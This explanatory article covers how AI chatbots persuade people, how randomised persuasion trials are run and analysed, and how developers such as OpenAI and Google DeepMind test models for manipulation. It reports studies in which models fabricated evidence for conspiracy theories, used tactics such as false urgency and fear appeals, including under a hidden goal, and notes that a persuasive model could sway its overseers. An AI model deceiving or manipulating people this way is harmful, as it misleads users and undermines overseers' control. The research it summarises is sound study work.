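# How persuasive AI chatbots are, and why interactive demonstrations are used to show it

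## What AI persuasion means and why it is measured

AI persuasion is a change in someone's attitude, belief or action caused by communication with an artificial intelligence (AI) system, usually a text chatbot. Most of what researchers know about it comes from experiments that use one kind of conversation. For example, an adult in Britain reads a policy statement, such as that councils should allow more building on protected countryside, and rates her agreement at 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. She then exchanges messages for about nine minutes with a chatbot that the researchers have instructed to argue for the policy. The chatbot responds to her objections as she raises them. Afterwards she rates the same statement at 42.

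The participant in this example is imaginary, but *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports real experiments of this form, with 76,977 UK adults, 707 political issues and 19 AI models. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven. One person's move from 30 to 42 proves little, since she might have raised her rating anyway after thinking again. Researchers therefore measure the persuasive effect as the difference in average final opinion between people who had a persuasive conversation and a control group who did not. One point on the 0–100 scale counts as one percentage point.

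### How a chatbot comes to argue a case

Such a chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns patterns in written language and produces text by predicting what is likely to come next. Developers first expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks. This stage, called pre-training, gives the model broad information about the world but does little to determine how it will behave towards a user. Developers then shape its behaviour through further training, called post-training. They may give the model sample conversations to imitate, or reward the outputs that human raters prefer and penalise the others. They can also train it specifically to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, trained some of their models on roughly 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations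 from their first study.

Prompting does not change the model. A prompt is text given to the model as input, and a chatbot's operator can include instructions that the user never sees. The simplest of the eight prompts in the 2025 experiments instructed the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Others directed it to use facts and evidence, to tell stories, or to draw out the participant's own views before making any argument. A prompt can also supply information. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) used an instruction that began "Your goal is to very effectively persuade users to stop believing in conspiracy theories". The researchers added a list of confirmed facts about the July 2024 shooting in Butler, Pennsylvania, because the model was trained before the shooting and had no other source of knowledge about it.

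More people could build a persuasive chatbot by prompting than by post-training. Anyone with access to a model can write a prompt in a few minutes, whereas post-training takes data, computing power and a way to alter the model.

Before chatbots became common, research on machine-written persuasion dealt largely with the static message, a single written argument that the participant reads and cannot answer. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of their participants a static message of about 200 words to compare with dialogue. In a dialogue, a participant can object that new houses would ruin her village, and the chatbot can respond about that village in its next reply. The dialogue moved opinion further than the static message in both of their comparisons, but the back-and-forth may not be the whole reason, because participants in a dialogue usually also read more text and spend longer on the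 subject.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Researchers disagree about how much the word "persuasion" should cover. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use it for reasoned argument, manipulation and mixtures of the two. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of the field, also use it this broadly. They exclude force and coercion, because persuasion works through a person's own thinking and she can in principle resist it. They include rational persuasion, which appeals openly to reason and evidence. Someone persuaded this way understands why she changed her mind and can stand by the change.

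Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. Deception, which creates false beliefs, is the clearest case, but a manipulator doesn't have to say anything false. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper about an interface for exposing manipulative tactics, gives the example of emotional framing, which can sway a judgement without addressing the merits of the argument.

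Some writers define persuasion more narrowly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses the word only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation. By his definition, a chatbot that wins someone over with invented statistics has not persuaded her. Under the broad definition, which Jones and Bergen describe as already common in AI research, it has persuaded her by manipulation. A headline that calls AI "persuasive" could use either definition, but in reports of experiments the word nearly always has the broad meaning.

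One case shows why the experiments rarely separate the two. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. One participant chose the claim that the government spreads "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly released by aircraft, to control people's behaviour, and rated their confidence in it at 49 out of 100. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with its ordinary safeguards in place, to argue for the theory and had permitted it to lie. It gave the participant fabricated evidence, and their confidence rose to 99. In a second conversation the model rebutted the false claims, and confidence fell to 10. This was an extreme case, chosen to illustrate the procedure. On average, confidence rose by 11.9 points among people who heard the case for their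 theory and fell by 12.9 among those who heard the case against.

The participant's rating rose to 99 because of deception and fell to 10 because of a correction, but a rating only measures how far an opinion moved, not why. To learn that, someone has to read the conversations, check the claims and look for manipulative tactics, and even then it is hard to know which sentence changed the participant's mind. Honest and dishonest methods are also hard to separate. Jones and Bergen point to the selective use of facts, which can mislead even when every statement is true. A model instructed to change someone's mind is likely to mix both kinds of method within one conversation.

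A measured persuasive effect is an estimate of how much a conversation influenced people, and it doesn't show whether the influence was fair. This was true even in a study that set out to isolate manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google model on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. It counted the manipulative cues in the model's messages separately from the changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour. It called the second measure "persuasive efficacy" because a participant might have responded to manipulative cues, to legitimate ones or to both. Messages with more manipulative cues did not consistently have more influence.

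Definitions of human lying and deception usually require intent, and philosophers dispute whether language models can intend anything. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023), an early analysis of AI persuasion, defines it without requiring intent, as any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs. Its example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot model LaMDA was sentient, although nobody at Google had meant it to convince him of that. Experiments in which researchers tell a model to persuade people measure what it can do under instruction, but provide much less evidence about accidental influence like this.

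### Attitudes, intentions and actions

Persuasion can change a person's attitudes, beliefs, intentions or actions. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, such as a policy, a candidate or a charity. A belief, as in the chemtrails case, is what a person takes to be true, and researchers measure beliefs much as they measure attitudes. An intention is what a person says she will do, and an action is what she does.

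Most studies measure only attitudes, because ratings are easy to collect and compare across topics. But a rating only approximates an attitude. Burtell and Woodside cite an older distinction by the psychologist Carl Hovland and his co-authors between an opinion, a person's usual answer to a specific question, and an attitude, the person's inclination to approach or avoid the thing itself. A slider on a screen records an opinion, and researchers hope that it reflects the attitude.

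In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) show that persuasion can affect attitudes, intentions and actions differently. A chatbot tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament. The researchers measured attitude by recording support for the petition on a seven-point scale, then measured intention by asking whether participants wished to sign. Those who said yes could go to a separate website to do so. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation and pressed the button. The versions of the chatbot that raised support the most did not produce the most signatures, and the researchers found no significant correlation between the two effects.

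Akbulut and colleagues used a similar progression in their study, from a stated belief to a commitment in principle to a decision involving money. A finding about ratings therefore does not justify predicting votes or purchases. Such a prediction may be a reasonable first guess when there is no better evidence, but the petition study gives reason to doubt it.

### Who wants the measurement

Companies that develop AI have a direct interest in measuring persuasion because they decide what their models will and will not do. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have referred to manipulation or related ideas in documents about their models, and Google's documentation for Gemini 3 includes test results on manipulation. The companies worry partly that customers will use their models for scams or covert propaganda. Another worry is that a model might become manipulative without being asked to. The *International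 AI Safety Report 2026* warns that training on human approval may reward a model for manipulating the people who give it. A sufficiently persuasive model could also convince its overseers to drop their objections.

Measuring persuasion lets developers find out whether a precaution works. When Costello and colleagues added an instruction to use only accurate arguments, the average rise in conspiracy belief shrank to about 4.6 points, while the model remained roughly as good at arguing people out of conspiracy theories. They could tell that this simple step greatly reduced the effect without eliminating it because they had measured the change in belief under each condition.

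Governments fear fraud, extremist recruitment and foreign influence, and they need evidence before they can regulate. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, took part in the 2025 experiments and in the petition study. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Regulators can hardly apply that test without some idea of how strongly a system influences people. The *Safety Report* warns that rules limiting manipulation will probably also restrict useful educational, emotional and commercial applications.

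Political campaigns, advertisers and charities all work to persuade people, and chatbots appeal to them largely because of their lower cost. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that a chatbot could win over a voter for between $48 and $75, including the expense of reaching people, against about $100 by traditional methods. Cheaper persuasion could reduce or increase existing inequalities of influence, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) considers both possibilities. Small charities and local activists might gain an advocate they could never have afforded. Alternatively, the biggest gains might go to large firms, wealthy campaigns and states, or to the companies that supply the models, which could choose the positions their systems will argue for.

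AI persuasion may also do good. Researchers have used chatbots to reduce belief in conspiracy theories and to address doubts about vaccines and climate change, and Simon mentions helping people to stop smoking. If conversations persuade mainly by supplying information, they might leave citizens better informed, provided that the information is true and better than what people would have read instead. The subject also bears on an old academic argument about how gullible people are. If people respond chiefly to good evidence, a chatbot that tells the truth should have a clear advantage over one that lies. But in the conspiracy experiment, chatbots shifted belief by about twelve or thirteen points in either direction, which casts some doubt on that view, at least when the chatbot is free to lie and nobody is present to contradict it.

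Jones and Bergen set out two reasons some scholars doubt that AI persuasion will change much. Advertisers and politicians have refined their techniques for generations, so machines may add little. Rival campaigns with equally good chatbots may also cancel each other out. Experiments can test the first claim by comparing chatbots with skilled human persuaders. The second is harder to test when each participant talks to one chatbot and no opponent.

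### From printed results to demonstrations

Findings like these are hard to convey in print. To explain a shift of ten points to general readers, Simon compared it to a customer who enters a bar mildly opposed to beer, talks to the barman and leaves lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine. The comparison gives a fair sense of the shift's size, but not of what the conversation is like or how fast it moves. In the contest with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues recorded AI replies that averaged 294 words and began to arrive in under a second, while elite debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Some organisations have responded with interactive demonstrations, meaning software or a live presentation in which the audience uses an AI system or watches it respond. A visitor might rate a policy, argue about it with a chatbot and rate it again, as a study participant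 would, but see their own result instead of an average.

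## How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers cannot separate the chatbot's influence from other causes using a visitor's before-and-after result, so they compare groups of people in a randomised trial, the method medical researchers use to test drugs. A trial that runs inside a questionnaire is called a survey experiment.

### The steps of a trial

Most participants in this research come from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. For the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues accepted only people who were fluent in English and passed a short writing test, which excluded those who could not or would not write proper replies. People took the test before joining a group, so it removed the same kinds of people from both groups.

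Each participant then received a random political issue and gave a first rating, which was the average of three related items, each on a 0–100 scale. Averaging several items reduces the effect of a careless click or an unusual interpretation of one sentence. The first rating records where each person started, which is needed later in the calculation.

Next, software randomly assigns each participant to a persuasive conversation or to the control group. If participants chose their group, the persuasive group might attract more people who enjoy an argument or change their minds easily. Random assignment spreads such people evenly between the groups, apart from chance variation. Researchers can then interpret a difference between the groups as the effect of the treatment plus random noise, according to EGAP's methods guide *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*.

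The control group's task also matters. In the contest between AI and expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues had control participants chat with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic. Because these participants also typed to a chatbot and answered the same questions twice, neither experience can explain a difference between the groups.

The conversation follows fixed rules. In that contest, the two sides had to take turns for two to ten rounds, and the chat ended if either side was silent for four minutes. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that human persuaders could not paste in AI-written text. They also did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine, which kept opinions of AI from affecting one group more than another, at least among participants who did not guess.

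Researchers also often withhold the purpose of the study. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) told American participants that the study was about how humans and AI interact and that the AI was neutral, but they had instructed it to argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants who do not expect persuasion are less likely to resist it on principle or go along with it out of politeness.

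Immediately after the conversation, participants answer the original questions again, with identical wording so that a change in the answers cannot come from a change in the questions. The researchers then debrief participants by explaining what the study was about. They do this mainly for ethical reasons, but it can limit what a study measures. Lin and colleagues debriefed their participants before the 2024 election because they did not want to influence real votes, so they have data on people's stated voting intentions but not on their actual votes.

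Some trials add a recontact, a second survey that asks the same questions weeks or months later to see whether the effect lasted. The people who return may differ from those who don't. Lin and colleagues reached 84% of their American participants after an average of 41 days, and found that the return rate did not depend on which candidate the chatbot had supported. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people five to ten months after their conversations about policy, 2,782 of about 4,000 answered.

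### Calculating the effect

To calculate the persuasive effect, researchers compare the control group with the treated group, the people who had the persuasive conversation. Suppose a trial gives these averages:

| Group | First rating | Final rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 46 | 58 | +12 |
| Control conversation | 46 | 48 | +2 |

The effect is 58 minus 48, or 10 percentage points (pp). The treated group rose by 12 points, but the control group rose by 2 without hearing any argument, perhaps because answering the question once made people think about it, or because a news story appeared that day. The treated group would presumably have risen by about 2 points without the conversation too, so the conversation accounts for only the other 10.

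In this example the groups started level. In a real trial chance usually leaves a small gap between the first ratings, and researchers adjust the effect to remove its influence:

Effect = (treated final − control final) − *b* × (treated first − control first)

All four terms are group averages. The number *b* is how much higher a person's final rating tends to be for each extra point on their first rating, among people in the same group. If *b* is 0.8 and the treated group had started at 48 instead of 46, the effect would be 10 − 0.8 × 2, or 8.4 points. Researchers estimate *b* and the effect together with a regression, a standard method for separating the influence of several factors on one outcome. In the contest with expert humans, the regression also included the issue under discussion and the number of conversations the participant had already had. Because many people took part more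 than once, it also allowed for some people giving higher ratings in general. Counting two conversations with one person as if they came from two people would make the result look more certain than it was.

A trial without a neutral group is harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues compared a chatbot that favoured Harris with one that favoured Trump, so the difference between the groups combines the effects of both chatbots. To estimate each effect separately, they used before-and-after changes, which can contain the error shown in the example above. General drift still doesn't easily explain their results, because the two groups moved in opposite directions.

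#### Standard deviations

A 10-point effect on a 0–100 scale cannot be compared directly with a half-point effect on a five-point scale, so researchers often divide each effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's ratings spread around the average. If the standard deviation on the 0–100 scale is 28 points, the 10-point effect is 10 ÷ 28, or about 0.36 standard deviations. This figure is called Cohen's *d*. Hedges' *g* is a version with a small correction for small samples.

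Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders. Nine used five-point scales, two used 101-point scales and one used a yes-or-no outcome. The researchers had to calculate a standardised effect for each comparison because the measures differed and none of the original studies had reported one.

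Standardised effects can also mislead. If the same 10-point shift occurred among people whose ratings had a standard deviation of only 20, the standardised effect would be 0.5. The conversation would have moved people just as far, but the effect would look larger because their ratings varied less to begin with.

#### Confidence intervals

Another random split of the same people would have given a slightly different answer. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 28, the interval around the 10-point effect would run from about 6.5 to 13.5 points. This range excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the effect.

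Adjusting for the first rating makes the confidence interval narrower, because it removes much of the spread in final ratings, most of which comes from people who already disagreed before the trial. If first and final ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the interval shrinks to between about 7.9 and 12.1. Without the first rating, the researchers would need almost three times as many participants to be equally precise. However, a confidence interval only accounts for chance. If participants changed their ratings just to be polite, a larger sample would not correct the error.

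### Choosing what to measure

Agreement scales are popular because they register small changes in opinion, but some of these changes may have no practical importance. One referee who reviewed Lin and colleagues' paper for *Nature* noted that a person who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little. Two others questioned the scale, which ran from 0 for Harris to 100 for Trump. A rating of 50 could mean that someone liked both candidates equally, disliked both or had no interest in either.

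A binary choice, such as whether to vote for a candidate, is closer to the decision that matters. Lin and colleagues responded to both objections partly by pointing to a separate question that asked how people would vote if the election were held that day, with third parties and not voting among the options. Those answers also shifted in the direction of the chatbot's arguments. But binary choices record less information. A 10-point shift from 46 to 56 would move a person from opposition to support, while a shift from 20 to 30 would leave another person opposed. The same average effect can therefore change many decisions or none, depending on where people start. The units also differ, because one percentage point on a binary outcome is one person in a hundred.

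Some studies ask people how convincing they found a message, a measure called perceived message effectiveness. It is easy to collect and does not require a rating before the message. However, people can admire an argument without accepting its conclusion. Hölbling and colleagues also warn that the measure may overestimate persuasion, because people may give the answer that seems socially desirable or misjudge how they would react in a real situation. They preferred measures closer to actual changes in belief or behaviour where these were available, but two of their 12 comparisons had only perceived message effectiveness.

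Donations are a stricter test because participants who agree have to give up money. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Here one percentage point means an extra penny donated per person on average. An average rise of 10 pence could mean that everyone gave 10 pence more, or that one person in ten gave the whole pound instead of nothing, so the researchers also reported separately how many people gave and how much the donors gave. A pound is a small sum, and they acknowledge that results could differ for large or regular donations.

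### Preregistration

With several outcomes, dozens of subgroups and many ways to run a regression, researchers can usually find something that looks like an effect. If they run 40 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold and no real effect exists, they should expect about two false positives. Preregistration guards against this. Before collecting data, researchers file a dated public plan that states their main outcome, their rules for excluding participants and the analysis they will run. Readers can then tell a planned test from a pattern someone noticed afterwards.

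Papers often contain both planned and unplanned results. Hackenburg and colleagues planned to test across all the models they studied whether larger models persuade better, but decided only later to run the test separately for two types of model. In the contest with expert humans, the researchers preregistered the four main studies but not the long-term follow-up. Unplanned results can be correct, but they deserve more caution until someone repeats them.

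Preregistered studies can still face disputes about multiple tests. A referee objected that Lin and colleagues' supplement contained more than 40 statistical models with no correction for their number. The authors replied that they had named one or two main outcomes per experiment in advance. They later added a correction, labelled their unplanned analyses as unplanned, and reported that their conclusions did not meaningfully change.

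### What could still go wrong

#### Guessing what the researchers want

Participants who rate a policy, hear an argument for it and then rate it again may well guess the study's purpose, and might raise their rating to be helpful. Psychologists call this a demand effect. A control group that has a neutral conversation cannot remove it, because people in that group hear no argument and so have no reason to change their ratings in a particular direction.

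Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for this problem by repeating five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants and telling some of them what the researchers expected to find. This did not alter the results. Even when participants were offered money for answers that fitted the hypothesis, they did not consistently give them. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, changed participants' beliefs about what the researchers wanted in 11 standard tasks. From the responses they estimated bounds on demand effects that averaged 0.13 standard deviations. In the worked example that would be about 3.6 points, which could account for a small persuasive effect but not one of 10 points. This is only a rough guide, because none of the tasks was a conversation with a chatbot.

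*Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, discusses a less reassuring possible explanation for these results, that people in online surveys fail to please researchers only because they barely read the questions. If so, the results may not apply to persuasion trials, where people write replies for ten minutes or more and have time to work out which view the chatbot is arguing for.

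Recontacting participants later provides better evidence that their views changed. Hackenburg and colleagues could still detect part of the AI's effect months later, and they argue that neither inattention nor a wish to please would easily explain this. Their argument is persuasive for the part that lasted, but the part that faded may not have been genuine. The donation results also help, since people are less likely to act out of politeness when it costs them money. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review by economists, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with participants' attempts to please researchers, and recommends estimating bounds on the size of this effect where doubts remain.

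#### Paid online samples

People who join a survey panel and agree to chat with an AI are not typical of the public. Random assignment makes the comparison fair among the people who took part, but the average effect could differ in another population. When a referee raised this point, Lin and colleagues accepted it and wrote that people who opt into such studies may show larger effects. Their data give some support for this, since effects were larger among participants who trusted AI more and smaller among those more involved in politics. A panel with many trusting or politically detached members would therefore overstate the average effect.

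Researchers usually repeat the experiment with other people and compare subgroups. Lin and colleagues also ran trials during elections in Canada and Poland and again found that the chatbots shifted participants' preferences. Repetition makes it less likely that the result came from one unusual sample, but all the participants had still agreed to take part. It also doesn't settle whether the effects carry over to daily life, where people aren't paid to keep talking to a chatbot.

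#### Unequal dropout

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but participants can drop out. Suppose stubborn participants find the persuasive chatbot irritating and close the window. A larger share of the treated group would then be easy to persuade, and the group's average would rise even if the chatbot had changed nobody's mind.

When few participants drop out, dropout can distort the results only slightly. In the 2025 experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment, and the rates differed somewhat between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues repeated their analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and their main results held. In the worked example, if 5% of the treated group left, the same assumption would reduce an effect of 10 points to about 9.5.

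The contest with expert humans needed a tougher check, because in two of its four studies fewer people dropped out when talking to an AI than to a human. The researchers used Lee bounds, a method that removes people from the group with the lower dropout rate until both groups have lost the same share. Removing those with the highest final ratings gives a pessimistic estimate, and removing those with the lowest gives an optimistic one. The AI's advantage over humans remained above zero even in the pessimistic estimate.

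#### Ceiling effects and starting views

Someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points, so if many participants start near the top, the average will understate what the chatbot can do. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this in their first experiment by choosing issues with moderate public support, so their average describes issues on which many people still have room to move. Lin and colleagues could not choose less divisive candidates, and many of their participants started at exactly 0 or 100. They therefore reported results separately for people who initially supported the chatbot's candidate and people who did not.

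Researchers can also avoid the ceiling by having the chatbot always argue against the participant's starting view, but they may then mistake ordinary variation in answers for persuasion. A person whose usual answer is about 60 might enter 75 one day through carelessness or a passing mood, and return to 60 the next time. If the chatbot argued against the policy in between, the 15-point drop would look like persuasion. A control group corrects for this only if the researchers score its members the same way, by counting movement away from their first answer.

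If the chatbot always argues against the participant's view, the average effect also covers only people who disagreed at the start. In the 2025 experiments, the typical effect was 9.4 points among all participants but 15.2 among those who initially disagreed. A study that included only opponents would find an effect of about 15 points, which a reader might mistake for the effect on the public as a whole.

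The main trials avoid both problems by choosing the chatbot's side regardless of the participant's opinion. Lin and colleagues assigned the candidate at random, so some Harris supporters heard the case for Harris. But the chatbot's instructions on turnout depended on the participant's starting view. It tried to make its candidate's supporters more likely to vote and opponents less likely. If turnout intentions changed differently in the two camps, either the people or the instructions could be the cause. Two of the referees asked Lin and colleagues to make this difference in instructions clearer.

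## How developers and regulators test models for persuasion

A full trial takes hundreds or thousands of participants, and a developer may release several models in a year. For this reason, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which explains how the company handles severe risks, describes two kinds of test. The company runs automated tests on every model the framework covers, then adds slower studies with experts or outside testers where it wants more evidence. The automated tests measure proxies, results that stand in for the harm itself. A proxy for persuasion is useful only if models that score higher on it also change people's minds more.

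### Asking people which argument is better

One shortcut uses human participants without the before-and-after ratings. Raters read arguments that other debaters have already exchanged and judge which is more persuasive. For *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 192 debates about government intervention in UK healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine AI systems built from three language models. Raters compared four-turn excerpts from two debates and chose the one in which the speaker made the more persuasive case, or called it a tie. They made 9,702 judgements.

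To turn these choices into a ranking, the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater a strength score. If two debaters have strengths *a* and *b*, the model predicts how often raters will prefer the first:

Probability = e^*a* ÷ (e^*a* + e^*b*)

Two debaters of equal strength would each win half the time. If the first were stronger by 1, raters would prefer that debater about 73% of the time.

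All nine AI systems ranked above all 13 students. But the software that ran the debates also declared winners under formal rules, under which debaters lost if they conceded their opponent's opening claim or withdrew their own. The AI systems did much worse on that measure, and the students were competitive. Raters also disagreed a great deal about individual excerpts, with agreement of 0.188 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

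Randomised trials have also found AI ahead of human persuaders, so the raters probably had the broad order right. But their choices, like perceived message effectiveness, don't show how far anyone's opinion would move. OpenAI's ChangeMyView test had the same limitation. A model replied to posts from the Reddit forum of that name, where people invite others to argue against their views, and human raters scored its replies alongside those of the forum's users. The test measured the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human one.

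In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic measured opinion change directly, using static messages to save effort. Participants rated their agreement with a claim, read a short argument for it written by a person or a Claude model, and rated their agreement again. Newer models were more persuasive than older ones, and arguments from Claude 3 Opus, then the company's strongest model, did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from human-written ones. This design is closer to a full trial than a ranking is, but it cannot measure how much more persuasive a model is when it can answer objections. The models tested are also now several generations old.

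### Models persuading other models

Tests run much faster when a second model replaces the human target, because developers can run thousands of conversations without recruiting anyone. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model played a con artist and another played someone with money to give away. OpenAI scored the con artist on how often it got a payment and how much of the money it obtained.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes similar tests of ten recent models. In one experiment, each model tried to reverse the attitude of another model that played a voter. The researchers measured how far the voter's opinion moved and counted any movement in the intended direction as a success. Success rates ranged from 82.2% to 98.8%. In another experiment, the models tried to manipulate votes and succeeded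 between 65.3% and 94.4% of the time.

The attitude experiment counted even a tiny shift as a success, so its success rates are less alarming than they sound. The two experiments also ranked the models differently. Doubao-Seed-1.8, made by ByteDance, had the lowest success rate at changing attitudes and the highest at manipulating votes. Models may be good at different kinds of persuasion, as the petition study suggested, but if so, neither score measures persuasiveness in general.

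The score also depends on the choice of target. Liu and colleagues argue that language models are easily persuaded because developers train them to please users. To correct this, they trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models on 9,566 records of human behaviour, with added reasoning about how people resist persuasion, then rewarded the models for keeping strongly held positions. The average opinion shift fell by 62% in the smaller model and 49% in the larger. This training could help protect AI agents from manipulation, but it also exposes a weakness in the test, because a persuader would look less than half as effective against the retrained smaller model even though its effect on people would be the same.

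An earlier experiment by the laboratory used human participants, on nine controversial topics, and found that more capable models were more persuasive. But Liu and colleagues tested the ten newer models only on other models, so nobody can check those scores against effects on people. For now, such scores are better evidence of how easily AI systems influence one another than of how well they persuade people.

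### Counting attempts to manipulate

A developer can also count how often a model tries to manipulate someone, whether or not it succeeds. Google DeepMind calls this the model's "propensity", and calls its success in changing beliefs or behaviour its "efficacy". For the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), testers had one chatbot play a user with a decision to make while Gemini 3 Pro talked to it. In some conversations they asked Gemini only to help the user decide. In others they told it to push a particular position and gave it manipulative tactics it could use.

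Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics in conversations with real people as well. They used a language model as a judge to look for eight tactics in each reply:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The score was the share of replies that contained at least one. The researchers checked the judge's accuracy on 499 messages that people had annotated.

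When researchers told the model to use these tactics, 30.3% of its replies contained one. They gave another version a hidden goal without telling it to manipulate, and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. Still, 8.8% of its replies contained a tactic. Developers can use counts like this to find a problem before release without manipulating anyone. If the counts also predicted changes in belief, developers could estimate a model's impact with little effort.

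Tests so far have not shown that models are more persuasive when they use manipulative tactics more often. In one study, researchers counted tactics only in conversations about public policy. One version of the model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often as the other, but their effects on participants did not differ significantly. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in participants' beliefs and behaviour, while maligning other groups and raising doubts about people's surroundings were associated with more change in belief. These correlations do not show which tactics work, because a model might, for example, appeal to fear only after a participant has resisted its other arguments. Google DeepMind also found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not significantly more effective at changing beliefs or behaviour.

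Simulated users also make the count of manipulative tactics less reliable. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, the model used more of these tactics with simulated users than with real people, probably because the real people behaved differently. A developer who tested only on simulated users would therefore have overestimated how often the model used such tactics with real people.

### Google DeepMind's threshold and its human studies

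In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which it uses to decide when a model needs extra precautions. The April 2026 version (Google DeepMind, 2026) still includes it. The framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model's abilities could increase the risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if additional harm on a severe scale could reasonably follow. Before releasing such a model publicly, the company would have to add safeguards and prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

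Google DeepMind relies mainly on human studies to decide whether a model is near this level, because counts of tactics don't show whether people change their minds. For Gemini 3 Pro, it recruited 610 people in the UK. Some talked to a chatbot that argued for a position, and the others read flashcards with common arguments for or against it. The researchers compared the groups with an odds ratio. For example, if 40 of 100 people changed their minds after the chat and 25 of 100 did after reading the cards, the odds would be 40 to 60 and 25 to 75, for an odds ratio of 2.

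Gemini 3 Pro did better than the cards on most measures, but its results were not close to the threshold at which the company would investigate further, and the company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. Because the cards were also persuasive, the odds ratio shows only what talking to the chatbot added to reading arguments. It cannot be converted into the persuasive effect from a trial with a neutral control conversation. If the chat and the cards each changed half the participants' minds, the odds ratio would be 1, which could be mistaken for no effect.

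The larger studies by Akbulut and colleagues used a similar comparison. They counted a "flip" when someone crossed the midpoint of a 0–100 scale in the direction the chatbot or the cards favoured. Like other yes-or-no outcomes, this measure doesn't capture even large changes that stop short of the midpoint.

These studies also tested whether results from one subject apply to another. In the finance study, participants divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US, between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a bonus on their choice. In the health study, they chose between two invented food supplements. The chatbot was most effective in finance and least effective in health. On health, the version without instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. This may be partly because the health cards were unusually persuasive,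 perhaps because they were presented as reviews from focus groups.

Results also differed significantly between participants in India and those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A study of 610 people in the UK is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would influence investors in India.

Researchers cannot ethically cause harm on a severe scale in an experiment, so they measure small changes, and experts have to judge what those changes might lead to. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of the nine studies, King (2026) warns that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. The framework describes its manipulation level as exploratory.

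### Severe risk or usage policy?

OpenAI once tracked persuasion as a possible severe risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously, but removed it from its framework in April 2025. The company now tracks a capability only if it can measure that capability and the capability could plausibly lead to severe harm. The harm must also be one that older tools could not have caused, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

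OpenAI stated that persuasion did not fit these criteria, but did not discuss them one by one. The severity and speed of the harm are probably the hardest to establish, because propaganda usually works slowly and other people have time to answer it. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, the company said it would instead rely on its published rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

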